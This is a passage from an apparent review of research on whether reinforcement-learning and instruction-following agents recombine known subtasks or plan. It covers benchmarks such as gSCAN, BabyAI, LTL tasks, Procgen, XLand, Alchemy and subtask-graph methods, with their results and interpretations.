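Spilsbury and colleagues reached 80% on H with a method called DemoGen, which uses three networks. Given the command "pull the cylinder while spinning", the first network generates related commands for the same grid, such as "push the cylinder while spinning" and "pull the cylinder hesitantly". The second, trained on the ordinary data, generates the actions for each. The third takes these worked examples and the original command and produces the answer. The score dropped to 21% when they removed the examples containing the command's verb, and to 30% when they removed those containing its adverb. They report that an earlier, more specialised network with extra supervision scored higher on H.

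DemoGen scored 3% on D and 0% on G. Even with ideal worked examples, chosen using knowledge of the benchmark, the results were 50% and 0%. Spilsbury and colleagues attribute the difference between D and G to the patterns in the training data. The third network is trained with the action names shuffled, so it can learn much of what it needs for "spin, then pull" from "spin, then push". About 6% of the training data has the pattern needed for D under some shuffling of the names, and about 0.0001% has the one needed for G. The method therefore does well where it can put a different action into a familiar pattern, which doesn't require comparing plans.

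A system that relies on hand-written rules solved all of the first 1,000 cases in each of the eight splits, A to H. In *Coupling Large Language Models with Logic Programming for Robust and General Reasoning* (Yang, Ishay and Lee, 2023), the language model GPT-3 translated each command into a few logical facts, and a logic program then found the target and produced the actions. With a smaller language model, the system made 17 mistakes, all in translating the command. Because people had written the rules, the system did not have to learn from demonstrations what the adverbs mean or how to move south-west. Its perfect score with GPT-3 therefore shows that gSCAN is easy for a system that already has the right rules.

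### When the actions interfere with each other

Qi and colleagues designed a task called TranSGrid that lacks gSCAN's simple routes. The network gets two 6 × 6 boards of digits and has to find a series of moves that turns the first into the second. A move shifts a row or column, swaps it with its neighbour, or rotates a 2 × 2 block. Later moves can undo or hide the effects of earlier ones, and any series that produces the target board counts as correct.

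The largest transformer, trained on 30 million examples, solved 79.63% of a test set generated in the same way as the training data. It solved 55.31% of puzzles chosen to include more interference between moves, and 15.75% of the hardest third of these. The reference solutions for that third took 9 to 12 moves, while those in training took at most 9, so length is part of the problem there. But the gap between the two test sets also appeared at lengths covered in training.

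Two variants help to explain the gap. In one, Qi and colleagues limited how much the moves interfered with each other. In the other, they gave the network all but the last move, which makes the task more like following an instruction. Both variants brought the success rate back to roughly the level of the ordinary test set. The gap therefore appears when moves interact and the network also has to find them itself, conditions that gSCAN hardly tests.

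A high score on TranSGrid would not prove that a network searches. Qi and colleagues built the puzzles partly from 12 combinations of moves whose side effects cancel out, and a network could store such combinations and reuse them, as Korf's program solves Rubik's Cube from a table. The low scores don't prove a lack of search either, because these transformers, like the standard gSCAN network, wrote out their answers without seeing the board change. Some of them may have failed because they lost track of it.

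## Can agents carry out known subtasks in a new order when they are told the order?

Agents can do this well if they have reliable skills and a way to track their place in the instructions. A 2017 system completed most instruction lists five times as long as any in its training. But when the instructions supply the order, success depends mostly on remembering progress and choosing the right skill. Looking ahead matters only where the way an agent completes one subtask affects the next. Some later work on formal instructions also tests this.

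### A pointer and a set of skills

*Zero-Shot Task Generalization with Multi-Task Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Oh, Singh and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent in a 3D world based on Minecraft. The agent sees small images and receives a list of instructions such as "visit sheep", "pick up 2 pig" and "transform cat" (transforming turns an object into ice). It must follow the list in order and earns its main reward only at the end. It gets no signal from the environment when it completes an individual item.

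In the first of two training stages, one network learned all the skills. It takes an image and a subtask (a verb and an object) and outputs an action and an estimate of whether the subtask is finished. Training covered 12 of the 18 combinations of three verbs and six objects. For instance, the agent practised visiting pigs and picking up cats, but never visiting cats.

To fill such gaps, Oh and colleagues added an analogy objective. The network represents each subtask as a vector, φ, and the objective makes the difference between two objects the same for every verb:

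$$\varphi(\text{visit cat}) - \varphi(\text{visit pig}) \approx \varphi(\text{pick up cat}) - \varphi(\text{pick up pig})$$

Three of these four subtasks are familiar, so they determine roughly where the vector for "visit cat" should lie. Two other terms in the objective push the vectors for different subtasks apart. Without them, the network could satisfy the equation by giving every subtask the same vector. The objective raised success on the unseen combinations from 34.8% to 99.5%.

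Training with analogies can also supply knowledge that the agent could not otherwise acquire. In one variant, "interact with" means picking up some kinds of object and transforming others. Nothing in the agent's experience shows which kind a cat is, and without analogies it succeeded in 2.2% of unseen cases. With analogies between cats and sheep, it succeeded in 99.7%. A high score on new combinations may therefore partly reflect information from the experimenters about which combinations are alike.

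In the second stage, a controller learned to use the skills. It stored the list of instructions and kept a pointer to one of them. At each update, it moved the pointer back or forward by one or left it in place. It then read the instruction there and passed a verb and an object to the skill network. The controller also learned when to update, so it could leave a skill running for many steps.

After training on lists of up to four instructions, the agent completed 95% of four-instruction lists. It completed 75% of 20-instruction lists when the individual instructions were familiar, and 56% when they were not. If mistakes are independent, 95% on four instructions implies 0.95⁵, or about 77%, on 20. This is very close to the 75% observed, although the agent had somewhat more time per instruction in the longer test. The lower success rate on longer lists of familiar instructions in new orders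 therefore comes almost entirely from the extra chances to make a mistake.

A "flat" agent, which chose every movement itself instead of calling on separate skills, completed 1% of the training lists and none of the long ones, even though it had practised the same subtasks beforehand. It struggled with instructions like "pick up 3 pig" because it couldn't tell when it had finished. It learned to move on to the next instruction with a small probability at every step, whatever it had done so far. The agent failed because it didn't remember its progress, so this result isn't evidence about whether it can plan.

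In a simpler 2D version, the flat agent completed 76% of the training lists but only 0.1% of lists of 20 instructions. It had learned to remove every object of the named kind, even when the instruction was to remove only one, which sometimes left no objects for later instructions. The subgoals interact here, but the agent could avoid the problem without foresight by doing only what the current instruction says.

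The full agent could also deal with interruptions. When a box occasionally appeared, the agent broke off its subtask to transform the box for a bonus, then resumed. A rule in the style of Nilsson's programs would do the same without weighing priorities: if there is a box, transform it; otherwise, follow the pointer. The agent needed to be able to switch subtasks at any time. When the controller could switch only after finishing the current subtask, it completed 31% of the training lists and none of the long ones. After each subtask, it tended to go looking for a box even when there was none, which wasted time.

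Oh and colleagues' agent never has to choose an order. Its success shows that it can track its progress, pick the right skill and start that skill from wherever the last one ended. The last of these is an achievement, since the robot policies that Zhang and colleagues tested had so much trouble with it. But an agent could do all three by reactive chaining, taking its cues from the instruction list.

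### BabyAI and its scripted teacher

BabyAI (Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau et al., 2019) has 19 levels of tasks, set in a grid of rooms containing doors, keys, balls and boxes. The agent sees a square of 7 × 7 cells in front of it, but not through walls or closed doors. Its instructions come from a small artificial subset of English with about 2.48 × 10¹⁹ possible sentences. In the easiest level, the agent walks to the only object in a room. The hardest, BossLevel, combines all 13 abilities that the levels test, such as finding a way through nine connected rooms and moving obstacles.

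Some instructions have several parts. "Then" and "after you" fix the order of the parts, while "and" leaves it to the agent. With "after you", the part mentioned second is done first, so "open the red door after you pick up the ball" means that the agent must pick up the ball before opening the door.

Instructions leave other subgoals unnamed. An agent told to go to a ball behind a locked door has to find a key of the door's colour, although the instruction doesn't mention one. The instruction no longer gives the whole sequence, but the agent can still learn a habit of looking for the matching key whenever a door is locked.

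Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues trained a separate network for each level by imitation, using a million demonstrations. The networks scored 95.4% on GoToSeq, which has sequences of "go to" instructions, 87.2% on GoToImpUnlock, which requires keys that the instructions don't name, and 77% on BossLevel. These early results are now mainly of historical interest.

The BabyAI experiments did not measure held-out recombination, because each network was tested on new examples of the level it had trained on. Many of the exact BossLevel sentences were probably new, given the size of the language, but nobody had deliberately kept any combination out of training. For a proper recombination test, one could train an agent on "pick up … then open …" and "open … then go to …", and test it on "pick up … then go to …".

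The demonstrations came from a scripted teacher that turns the instruction into a stack of subgoals and always works on the top one. If the task is to pick up a grey box, then go to a grey key and open a door, the stack, from the top, is: go next to the box, pick it up, drop it, go next to the key, go next to a door, open it. If the door turns out to be locked and the teacher lacks the key, it puts "go next to the matching key" and "pick it up" on top of the stack. If it has to explore to find the key, or open more doors to explore, it adds those subgoals on top too. When they are done, the teacher returns to the original task.

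The teacher uses internal search only to find routes. It keeps a map of the cells it has seen and looks for the shortest path to an object, a door or the nearest unexplored cell. It doesn't compare different orders of subgoals. In the example above, "and" joins the key and the door, so either could come first, but the stack follows the order in the instruction. Since the teacher can solve every level, no BabyAI level requires an agent to search for an order.

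The "and" instructions could still serve as a small test of planning, because one order is often shorter than the other. The success rate doesn't measure whether the agent picks the shorter order, since both count as correct if the agent finishes in time. Training a network to imitate the teacher also does little to teach it to pick the shorter order.

### A held-out sequence in BabyAI-Text

Carta, Romac and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning*, held out a combination of subtasks from training. They made a version of BabyAI that describes each scene in words, such as "You see a green ball 3 steps forward", and used Flan-T5, a language model with 780 million parameters (small by present standards), to choose the actions. They trained it by trial and error for 1.5 million steps on a mixture of tasks, including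 "pick up A", "pick up A then go to B" and "go to B after pick up A". They then tested it on picking up A and then picking up B, worded with either "then" or "after".

The trained model succeeded in 12% of these cases, compared with 5% for random actions and 2% or 7% for the same model before training (the paper gives both figures). New words caused much less difficulty. The model completed 89% of its ordinary mixture of tasks, and 87% when the objects had names it had not seen in training.

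The model hadn't mastered even the familiar sequences, completing only 22% of the trained tasks with "then" and 17% of those with "after", so the 12% doesn't show an inability to recombine what it had mastered. These low rates don't show in the 89% average because the easy tasks finish sooner and therefore come up more often.

The new task also requires a step that isn't in the instruction. The agent can't pick up B while holding A, so it has to drop A first. It had practised dropping things in another task, "put A next to B", but there the instruction called for it.

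Memory may be a further obstacle, because the model's input includes only the last three observations and the last two actions. This hardly matters in "pick up A then go to B", since the agent is still carrying A on the way to B and each observation lists what it carries. In the new task, it has to put A down, and a few steps later nothing in its input shows that it picked A up and so completed the first half. It could avoid this by carrying A to B and dropping it there, much as in "put A next to B", but it hadn't mastered that task either.

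For these reasons, the result is very weak evidence about planning. A more informative version of the experiment would use an agent that already completes nearly all the familiar sequences, and would give it a record of what it has done.

### Instructions in temporal logic

Some researchers avoid the ambiguities of English by writing instructions in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for describing what happens over time. Its basic units are facts that a program can check, such as "the agent is in the blue zone". F means "at some point", G means "always", and U means "until". "Reach blue, then green" becomes F(blue ∧ F green), where ∧ means "and". "Reach yellow, and avoid blue until then" becomes ¬blue U yellow, where ¬ means "not".

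In *LTL2Action*, Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues (2021) trained agents to follow such instructions in task families with up to 10³⁹ members. After each step, a procedure called progression rewrites the instruction to contain only what remains to be done. For example, once the agent has reached blue, F(blue ∧ F green) becomes F green. A neural network encodes the structure of the remaining formula and passes the encoding to the policy. The agent therefore doesn't have to remember its progress, which was a major difficulty for the flat agent and probably for Flan-T5.

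Many other systems simplify further by splitting the instruction into subgoals and showing the policy one subgoal at a time. Vaezipoor and colleagues call this approach myopic. For example, an agent in a corridor might have to reach an A and then a B, with one A two steps to its left, another A three steps to its right, and a B one step beyond the A on the right. A policy given only the first subgoal goes left to the nearer A and needs 2 + 6 = 8 steps to finish, while going right takes 3 + 1 = 4.

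A myopic policy can also fail to complete a task. In one of Vaezipoor and colleagues' examples, doors lock behind the agent, and two rooms each contain an A but only one contains a B. A myopic policy chooses a room without taking the later goal, B, into account, so it completes only half of the tasks.

One remedy is to give the policy more of the instruction. In *Generalizing LTL Instructions via Future Dependent Options* (2022), the skill for reaching the next subgoal also receives the list of subgoals that come after it. Jackermeier and Abate (2024), in *DeepLTL*, combine this idea with an explicit search:

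1. During training, the agent practises random sequences of subgoals, some of which include things to avoid. It learns a policy and a value function, *V*, which estimates how well the policy will do on a given sequence from a given situation.
2. At test time, a program converts the instruction into an automaton, a diagram of the possible stages of progress.
3. A depth-first search lists the ways through the diagram that satisfy the instruction. Each is a sequence, σ, of things to reach and avoid.
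4. The agent follows the sequence with the highest estimated value in the current situation, *s*:

$$\sigma^* = \arg\max_{\sigma} V(s, \sigma)$$

The policy receives the whole chosen sequence and not only its first subgoal.

Steps 3 and 4 are internal search over subgoals, so DeepLTL's success with instructions like "reach green or yellow" is partly due to planning. We know this from the design rather than the score, because Jackermeier and Abate wrote the search procedure themselves and training supplied only the estimates. If the instruction lists single subgoals in a fixed order, there is normally only one sequence to choose, so any looking ahead has to come from the policy.

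### What attending to later subgoals changes

Jackermeier and Abate compared DeepLTL with LTL2Action and with GCRL-LTL, an earlier system that searches through the automaton but gives its policy only the next subgoal. Two of the tests used LetterWorld, a 7 × 7 grid with 12 letters, each appearing twice. In the first, the agent had to visit 12 letters in a given order. In the second, it had to visit six, avoiding a particular letter on the way to each. A third test used a room with coloured zones.

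| System | 12 letters: success | 12 letters: average steps | Six letters with avoidance: success | Coloured zones: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 89% | 47.8 | 13% | 50.2% |
| GCRL-LTL | 93% | 60.2 | 62% | 9.2% |
| DeepLTL | 98% | 43.3 | 95% | 79.6% |

On the 12-letter task, GCRL-LTL succeeds almost as often as DeepLTL but takes 39% more steps. A myopic policy would be expected to show this pattern, because it can always reach the next letter eventually but often picks the wrong copy of it. LTL2Action, whose policy has access to the rest of the instruction, fails more often than GCRL-LTL but takes fewer steps when it succeeds. The systems also differ in other ways, so looking ahead may not explain the whole gap.

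An agent can look ahead in this sense without internal search. A rule such as "prefer the copy that is closer to the next letter" would provide much of the benefit. The 12-letter lists are also new mainly in their length. DeepLTL trained on sequences of up to three subgoals in this world, and 12 letters form only 1,320 ordered triples of different letters, so its 15 million training steps could easily have covered nearly all of them. An agent that considers the next one or two letters at each point should therefore do well.

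Success rates can mislead about which agents plan, as a task with coloured zones shows. The agent had to avoid blue until it reached either green or yellow, and also had to visit magenta at some point. The zones were placed so that yellow was the safer choice. GCRL-LTL's search over subgoals selected green because it ignored the need to avoid blue when it compared the options. GCRL-LTL succeeded in 9.2% of attempts, while LTL2Action, which has no explicit search over subgoals, succeeded in 50.2%.

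Complicated instructions aren't necessarily harder to follow. DeepLTL succeeded in 98% of attempts on a formula with 11 different letters and an automaton of 656 states. It succeeded in only 82% on a much shorter formula, which required reaching F while avoiding five other letters, and then reaching G. Jackermeier and Abate conclude that the difficulty depends mainly on how the environment works.

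Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, changed both the policy and the way it receives subgoals. An attention mechanism lets later subgoals affect how the policy represents the current one, so it can, for example, avoid a room that locks on entry if the next subgoal is outside. They also write each subgoal as a short logical formula, such as "A and not C", whereas DeepLTL lists every acceptable combination of facts separately. An agent that has learned to achieve A and B separately can then use what it has learned about "and" to achieve both at once, which is a different kind of recombination from putting them in a new order. They report that the system clearly outperforms earlier ones in a variety of domains.

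An agent that attends to one subgoal at a time can still perform well. *One Subgoal at a Time* (2025) presents GenZ-LTL, which works this way. On a group of four tasks with coloured zones, GenZ-LTL succeeded in 95% of attempts and broke the rules in 4%, while DeepLTL succeeded in 9% and broke the rules in 23%. GenZ-LTL also needed fewer steps on average. Presumably, avoiding forbidden zones reliably mattered more in these tasks than approaching each subgoal from the best side.

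A more direct test of whether a policy accounts for later subgoals keeps the map and the first subgoal fixed and changes only the second. The agent starts midway between two As, with a B beside one and a C beside the other, and is told "A then B" in some trials and "A then C" in others. A myopic policy would choose between the As in the same way under both instructions. If the agent consistently heads for the A beside its second subgoal, that subgoal is influencing its first move, although the agent may be following a learned rule rather than comparing routes.

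## Does training in procedurally generated worlds teach agents to recombine subgoals?

Training in procedurally generated worlds helps agents with new tasks, but it is usually unclear how much of the improvement comes from recombination. A procedural generator is a program that builds levels or whole tasks by making random choices within limits its designers set. It can vary a world's layout, its appearance, the rules for how things change, and the goal. Of the 55 environments Kirk and colleagues surveyed, 76% varied the starting state, which includes the layout, and 53% varied what the agent sees. Only 36% varied the goal and 35% the rules, which are harder to engineer.

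### New levels and new combinations

Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, introduced Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games with randomly generated levels but fixed rules and aims. In Heist, the player has to steal a gem from a maze blocked by locks of up to three colours, and each key opens locks of its own colour. The generator creates a new maze for every level and places the keys and locks at random, as long as the level remains solvable.

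A new level of Heist has a new maze but rarely a new combination of subgoals. With three colours, there are only 15 sequences in which the player can collect keys: three with one key, six with two and six with three. Cobbe and colleagues recommend training on 500 levels and testing on others. Even a sequence that occurs in 1% of levels has a 99.3% chance of appearing at least once in those 500.

In most Procgen games, agents scored much better on their training levels than on new ones, and closing the gap could take 10,000 training levels. But Procgen's designers made the games depend mainly on recognising objects and reacting to them well, so the gap probably has little to do with the order of subgoals.

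Training on random levels prevents agents from succeeding by learning only a fixed sequence of levels. When Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on the same levels in the same order every time, the agents became competent at the first several, but tests on randomly chosen levels showed that they had learned almost nothing that generalized.

Kirk and colleagues distinguish generators that accept only a random seed, a number that determines the whole level, from generators that let researchers set individual features. With a seed alone, researchers can choose only how many levels to train on, and they can't easily verify that a test level contains a new combination. If they can set the features, they can choose exactly which combinations to hold out of training. For example, they might train an agent with low friction at normal gravity and with low gravity at normal friction, then test it with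 low friction and low gravity together.

An experimenter could do something similar in Heist by working out the key order each level requires, removing every training level in which red comes before blue, and testing the agent on levels with that order. The mazes could stay random. Kirk and colleagues recommend this kind of mixture, in which the experimenter controls the features of interest and the rest are randomly generated.

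### XLand and the first attempt

XLand, a 3D world with ramps, movable objects and up to three players, also varies the goals. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes a version in which each goal joins simple conditions, from a set of 212, with "and" and "or". One example is holding a purple sphere while near a yellow one. The agent sees the scene and its own goal, and earns reward for every moment the goal holds, but it can't observe the reward.

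Stooke and colleagues removed from training every world that matched a test world and every game that matched a test game, even if the two games differed only in the colours of the objects. This is a much stricter separation than Procgen's, but a "game" here means the goals of all the players together, so an agent could have practised its own test goal against an opponent whose goal differed from the one in the test. Hide-and-seek, for instance, never occurred in training, but the seeker's goal of seeing the other player did. Particular pairs of conditions could also have appeared in training within other goals.

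XLand goals also describe a situation and not a sequence. Any required order comes from the layout, and often there is none.

The final agent earned some reward in 95% of the test tasks, and Stooke and colleagues concluded that the rest were impossible. Earning some reward is an easy standard to meet, because the goal has to hold for only one of 900 time steps. On a separate set of 42 hand-written tasks, the agent's average reward was 585.

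These tests are zero-shot, since the agent's network no longer changes and each test is a single two-minute game. But the agent can still try things out during the game. In one task, it had to put a black cube and a yellow cube near a purple one, without the black and yellow cubes being near each other. The solution is a row with purple in the middle. The agent brought the cubes together, looked at them and rearranged them repeatedly until it found an arrangement that worked after about 50 seconds, and then it stopped. This required it to recognise that it had reached the goal, but not to work out an arrangement in advance.

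Goals with an "or" give the agent a choice. In another task, it was about to take a black pyramid to an orange floor when it saw a yellow sphere. It put the pyramid near the sphere instead, which also satisfied the goal. Stooke and colleagues had designed its network to estimate the reward from each alternative and favour the best. This is close to internal search, but the network is built to compare only the alternatives listed in the goal, not the possible sequences of steps towards them.

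Some of the agent's failures are more relevant to looking ahead. In one group of hand-written tasks, the target lay beyond a chasm, and the agent had to build a ramp to get across. It fell in and couldn't get out. The generator never produced inescapable areas, so even millions of random layouts couldn't teach the agent to avoid them. The failure is hard to interpret for the same reason as the pigeons' use of the spiky box. An agent that searched a world model without traps would also have fallen in.

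### Learning over several attempts

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (DeepMind, 2023) adds production rules to XLand. Each rule has a condition and a list of products. For example, when a yellow sphere is near a black cube, both might disappear and a purple cube appear. If another rule needs a purple cube, the two rules form a chain. Subgoals can interact because combining the wrong pair may use up objects the agent needs later.

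The experimenters can show the rules to the agent, AdA, or hide some or all of them. During training, AdA gets up to six trials at a task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. The world returns to its starting state after each trial, but AdA keeps its memory. Unlike the 2021 agent, it receives its reward as an input, so it can tell when something has worked. On hand-written tasks kept out of training, AdA improved within minutes, about as quickly as trained human players. In one example, it spent the first trials uncovering the hidden rules, then found a solution, and later found a more rewarding one.

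Such learning is impressive, but it is a different kind of evidence from zero-shot recombination. If the rules are hidden, no agent can work out a solution before it has tried something. Suppose a task has four objects, only one of the six possible pairs is right, and choosing a wrong pair fails the trial. An agent can master this task by remembering what it has tried, without predicting anything. If it tries untested pairs at random until it finds the right one, then repeats that pair, its success rate rises from 17% on the first trial to 50% on the third and 100% on the sixth.

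First-trial success with visible rules is better evidence, because the agent has the information to work out a chain in advance. Experimenters could also let the agent discover separately that A and B make C, and that C and D make E, then provide only A, B and D and ask for E. If there were also other pairs that combine but don't lead to E, going straight to the right chain would show that the agent can recombine what it has just learned. Without such pairs, an agent that simply combines whatever it can would also succeed.

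AdA's design doesn't show whether it searches. Part of its network learns to predict rewards and values, but only four steps ahead, or about half a second. If AdA compares whole chains of rules, it must do so elsewhere in the network.

### Holding out chains of rules

Exact hold-outs are easier in a simpler grid world such as *XLand-MiniGrid* (2023), which provides millions of ready-made tasks that combine rules and goals freely. According to *XLand-100B* (2024), the rules change the world when their conditions hold, while the goals only check it. Since the rules and goals are explicit, a program can trace which chain of rules leads to each goal. An experimenter could then remove every training task in which one particular rule produces an input for another, but keep tasks that use either rule without the other.

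Splitting the list of tasks at random wouldn't ensure that the test tasks require new chains of subgoals, because two different tasks can require the same chain. XLand-MiniGrid hides its rules from the agent by default, so a zero-shot test would have to reveal them. The environment runs at millions of steps per second, so it is practical to repeat the experiment with many different sets of held-out chains.

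*Craftax* (2024) introduces a more complex world with long-term dependencies, on which the methods of that time made little progress. Its random worlds are less suitable for testing whether agents recombine subgoals. According to Kirk and colleagues, only the starting state varies in Crafter, the game it builds on. The steps therefore depend on each other in the same way in every world, and an agent can learn one order and reuse it. An agent may score low in such a game because the task is long or exploration is difficult, even if the task requires no new combination of subgoals.

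### Alchemy

Wang, King and colleagues (2021) found that strong agents failed at *Alchemy*, a procedurally generated task, and traced the cause through further experiments. The player has a table with three stones, 12 potions and a cauldron. Dipping a stone in a potion can change the stone's size, colour or shape, and also its value. The player scores a stone's value by dropping it into the cauldron. An episode has ten one-minute trials. The "chemistry", which determines what the potions do and which stones are valuable, stays the same throughout an episode and changes between episodes.

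Behind every chemistry is the same kind of structure. Each stone has three hidden properties, *c*₁, *c*₂ and *c*₃, which are either −1 or +1. Its value is

$$R = \begin{cases} 15 & \text{if } c_1 + c_2 + c_3 = 3 \\ c_1 + c_2 + c_3 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Each potion changes one property in one direction, and potions come in fixed pairs with opposite effects, such as red and green. Three quarters of episodes also restrict when a potion works.

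Suppose *c*₁ can change only while *c*₂ is −1, and a stone has the properties (−1, +1, +1), so it is worth 1. To perfect it, the player must lower *c*₂, raise *c*₁, and then restore *c*₂. The first step undoes a subgoal that was already met and reduces the stone's value to −1, so a player who only used potions that raise the value would leave the stone as it is.

Wang and colleagues tested two agents, IMPALA and VMPO, and compared them with three hand-written programs. The random program dips a stone in potions at random until the stone reaches the top value. The ideal observer tracks every chemistry that fits its observations and searches exhaustively for the best actions in the current trial. The oracle also searches, but is given the chemistry from the start.

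| Player | Average score |
|---|---|
| IMPALA | 140.2 |
| Random program | 145.7 |
| VMPO, symbolic version | 155.4 |
| VMPO | 156.2 |
| Ideal observer | 284.4 |
| Oracle | 288.5 |

The agents had probably encountered most of the test chemistries in training, so novelty can't explain their low scores. They trained on 4.44 million episodes of the 3D game, an average of more than 26 for each of the 167,424 possible chemistries. However, they weren't told which chemistry applied.

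The symbolic version of the game replaces the images with a list of the stones' and potions' features, and a single action puts a chosen stone into a chosen potion. VMPO's score hardly changed, so neither seeing nor moving around was the main obstacle. The agent could have learned a good deal about the chemistry from the stones it dipped, but it didn't use this information. The ideal observer used fewer potions in the tenth trial than in the first, but VMPO did not. VMPO's choices also fitted a model that ignores the opposite effects of paired potions better than one that uses them.

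Wang and colleagues then trained and tested VMPO with extra information. In the symbolic version, an agent that received the chemistry as an input scored close to the ideal observer. An agent that received only the list of chemistries still possible scored somewhat lower, but far higher than an agent without extra information. In the 3D version, the same information helped less unless the agent also received the symbolic description of the scene. The remaining difficulty in 3D was therefore mainly relating the chemistry to what the agent saw, rather than carrying out longer sequences of movements.

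The agent did better, without any extra information at test time, when it was also trained to predict how many stones and potions of each kind were present. In the symbolic version, this brought its score close to the ideal observer's. Apparently, representing the objects better was enough for the agent to start working out the chemistry.

VMPO chose potions well once it knew the chemistry, so its original scores alone don't show that it couldn't plan a sequence of potions. But choosing well doesn't prove that it searched internally. For an agent that knows what each potion does, the best next potion depends mostly on which of eight states the stone is in and which of 109 sets of restrictions applies. This makes 872 cases, few enough to learn as habits. Comparing plans might still help when potions run short, since three stones share 12 potions.

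### Using a generator to test planning

A generated test can provide evidence about planning only if there is a record of which combinations the agent has practised. Knowing what the generator can produce isn't enough, because the agent may not train on a random sample of those tasks. In XLand, for instance, the training program kept rejecting tasks that were too easy or too hard for the current agent. The record should also include the order in which the agent reached the subgoals. An agent on its way to the red key may pick up the blue one first and so practise an order that the experimenter meant to hold out.

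New combinations should be no harder than familiar ones in other respects. If they need longer routes, the extra length may explain a drop in the score. One solution is to train two groups of agents and swap their training and test combinations. Each combination is then familiar to one group and new to the other, so differences in difficulty cancel out.

The subgoals also have to interact often enough to matter, which random levels don't guarantee. A generator helps because it can produce enough levels to select from. If reactive chaining works in 95% of random levels, an experimenter can generate 10,000 and test only on the 500 or so in which chaining fails.

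## Can an agent solve new combinations without searching?

An agent can often solve new combinations without generating and comparing sequences. It can use predictions it stored during training, or make a quick calculation based on how the subtasks depend on each other. Which new combinations it can solve this way depends on what has changed since training. When researchers added an explicit search to the same agent, it usually did even better.

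### Passing reward backwards

In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Zero-shot Generalization with Subtask Dependencies*, Sohn, Oh and Lee (2018) gave an agent a graph of each task's subtasks, with their rewards and preconditions, but left the agent to choose the order. In a mining game, for example, lighting a furnace requires firewood or coal, and mining iron requires a stone pickaxe. The agent has to find an order that collects as much reward as possible in a limited time. It has already learned to carry out the subtasks, and only the graphs are new. A second game, Playground, uses randomly generated graphs. Some of its subtasks are traps, which give a small immediate reward but can make other subtasks impossible.

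The method starts from a formula. Let *x*ᵢ be 1 if subtask *i* is done and 0 if not, let *e*ᵢ be 1 if its preconditions are met and 0 if not, and let *r*ᵢ be its reward. The formula credits half of each reward for meeting the preconditions and half for doing the subtask:

$$U = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i r_i\,(x_i + e_i)$$

The agent then needs to know how much *U* would rise if a given subtask were slightly more complete. Ordinary logic gives no useful answer. If a treasure requires both a key and a map, getting only the key changes nothing. Sohn and colleagues therefore replaced AND and OR with smooth curves that give partial credit. The resulting policy is

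$$\pi = \text{softmax}\left(\nabla_x \tilde{U}\right) = \text{softmax}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}r + \tfrac{1}{2}r^\top \nabla_x \tilde{e}\right)$$

The tildes mark smoothed quantities, ∇ₓ is the rate of change as each subtask becomes more complete, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. A subtask's score is half its own reward plus a share of the rewards it helps unlock.

Suppose a treasure worth 10 requires a tool worth nothing. With the curves that Sohn and colleagues used in Playground, the tool scores ½ × 10 × 0.42, or about 2.1. A coin worth 1 scores 0.5, so the agent is about five times as likely to go for the tool as for the coin. If the treasure required two tools, each would score about 0.5 at first, but once the agent had one, the other would score 2.1. A trap that blocks the treasure gets a lower score, because completing it reduces *U*.

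Reward can propagate back over several links only if the smoothed result at one level is used as input to the next. The published formula doesn't show this explicitly, but Sohn and colleagues report that every subtask connected to the final reward gets a non-zero score.

Sohn and colleagues then trained a neural network to imitate the formula and improved the network by trial and error. The network also receives the map as input, so it can take distances into account. The table gives scores in Playground, where 0 is the score of random choices and 1 is the best possible score, which they found by exhaustive search. The greedy agent always does the available subtask with the largest reward.

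| Test graphs | Subtasks | Layers | Greedy | Formula | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same size as in training | 13 | 4 | 0.164 | 0.721 | 0.820 |
| More subtasks | 15 | 4 | 0.144 | 0.682 | 0.785 |
| One more layer | 16 | 5 | 0.178 | 0.623 | 0.715 |
| Two more layers | 16 | 6 | 0.228 | 0.424 | 0.527 |

These are new dependencies between familiar subtasks, the kind of novelty that makes reactive chaining hardest. The simplest habit does badly on them. The last two sets of graphs have the same number of subtasks and time limits, and the last has no traps, so its lower scores are probably due to its longer chains of preconditions.

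Sohn and colleagues also compared the network with Monte Carlo tree search, but only on the 15-subtask graphs and the mining game. This method tries out sequences in a simulator and concentrates on those that have gone well so far. It needed about 32,000 simulations to match the network on the graphs and about 11,000 in the mining game. The search was fairly weak, since it explored only the first seven or ten subtasks systematically and chose the rest at random. When the network guided the same search, the score on the graphs rose from 0.785 to about 0.97 with 33,000 simulations, while exhaustive search took about 648 million simulations.

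### Is this planning?

Sohn and colleagues write that their method approximates the solution of a search problem "without performing any search". This is true in that the formula never generates a sequence of subtasks, but it does use a world model, the graph, at decision time. It traces consequences back from the reward, and it can pick a tool that has no value in itself because of what the tool makes possible later. This would count as planning to some extent under Guez and colleagues' behavioural approach, but it would fail the test of Bush and colleagues, who require an agent to form plans and evaluate them.

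The difference can lead the agent to a worse choice. Suppose the coin in the earlier example is worth 5 and there is time for only two subtasks. Getting the tool and then the treasure earns 10. Taking the coin first leaves time for only one more subtask, so the agent ends up with 5. The formula scores the coin at 2.5 and the tool at 2.1, so the agent picks the coin about 60% of the time. A search would find the better sequence immediately. The formula takes later rewards into account without internal search, but it scores subtasks one by one, regardless of whether those rewards can be collected together in the time left.

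The network is harder to classify. It consists of copies of a few small networks connected in the shape of the graph, so it gets deeper as the chains get longer and isn't limited by a fixed number of layers. Information passes up from the preconditions and back down from the rewards, and after further training this could involve more than the formula does. But when Sohn and colleagues skipped the imitation stage, the network scored only 0.046 on graphs of the training size. Its ability to look ahead therefore came largely from a hand-designed formula applied to dependencies that people had supplied, which makes the result poor evidence that training on rewards alone would produce the same ability.

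### Keeping a library of predictions

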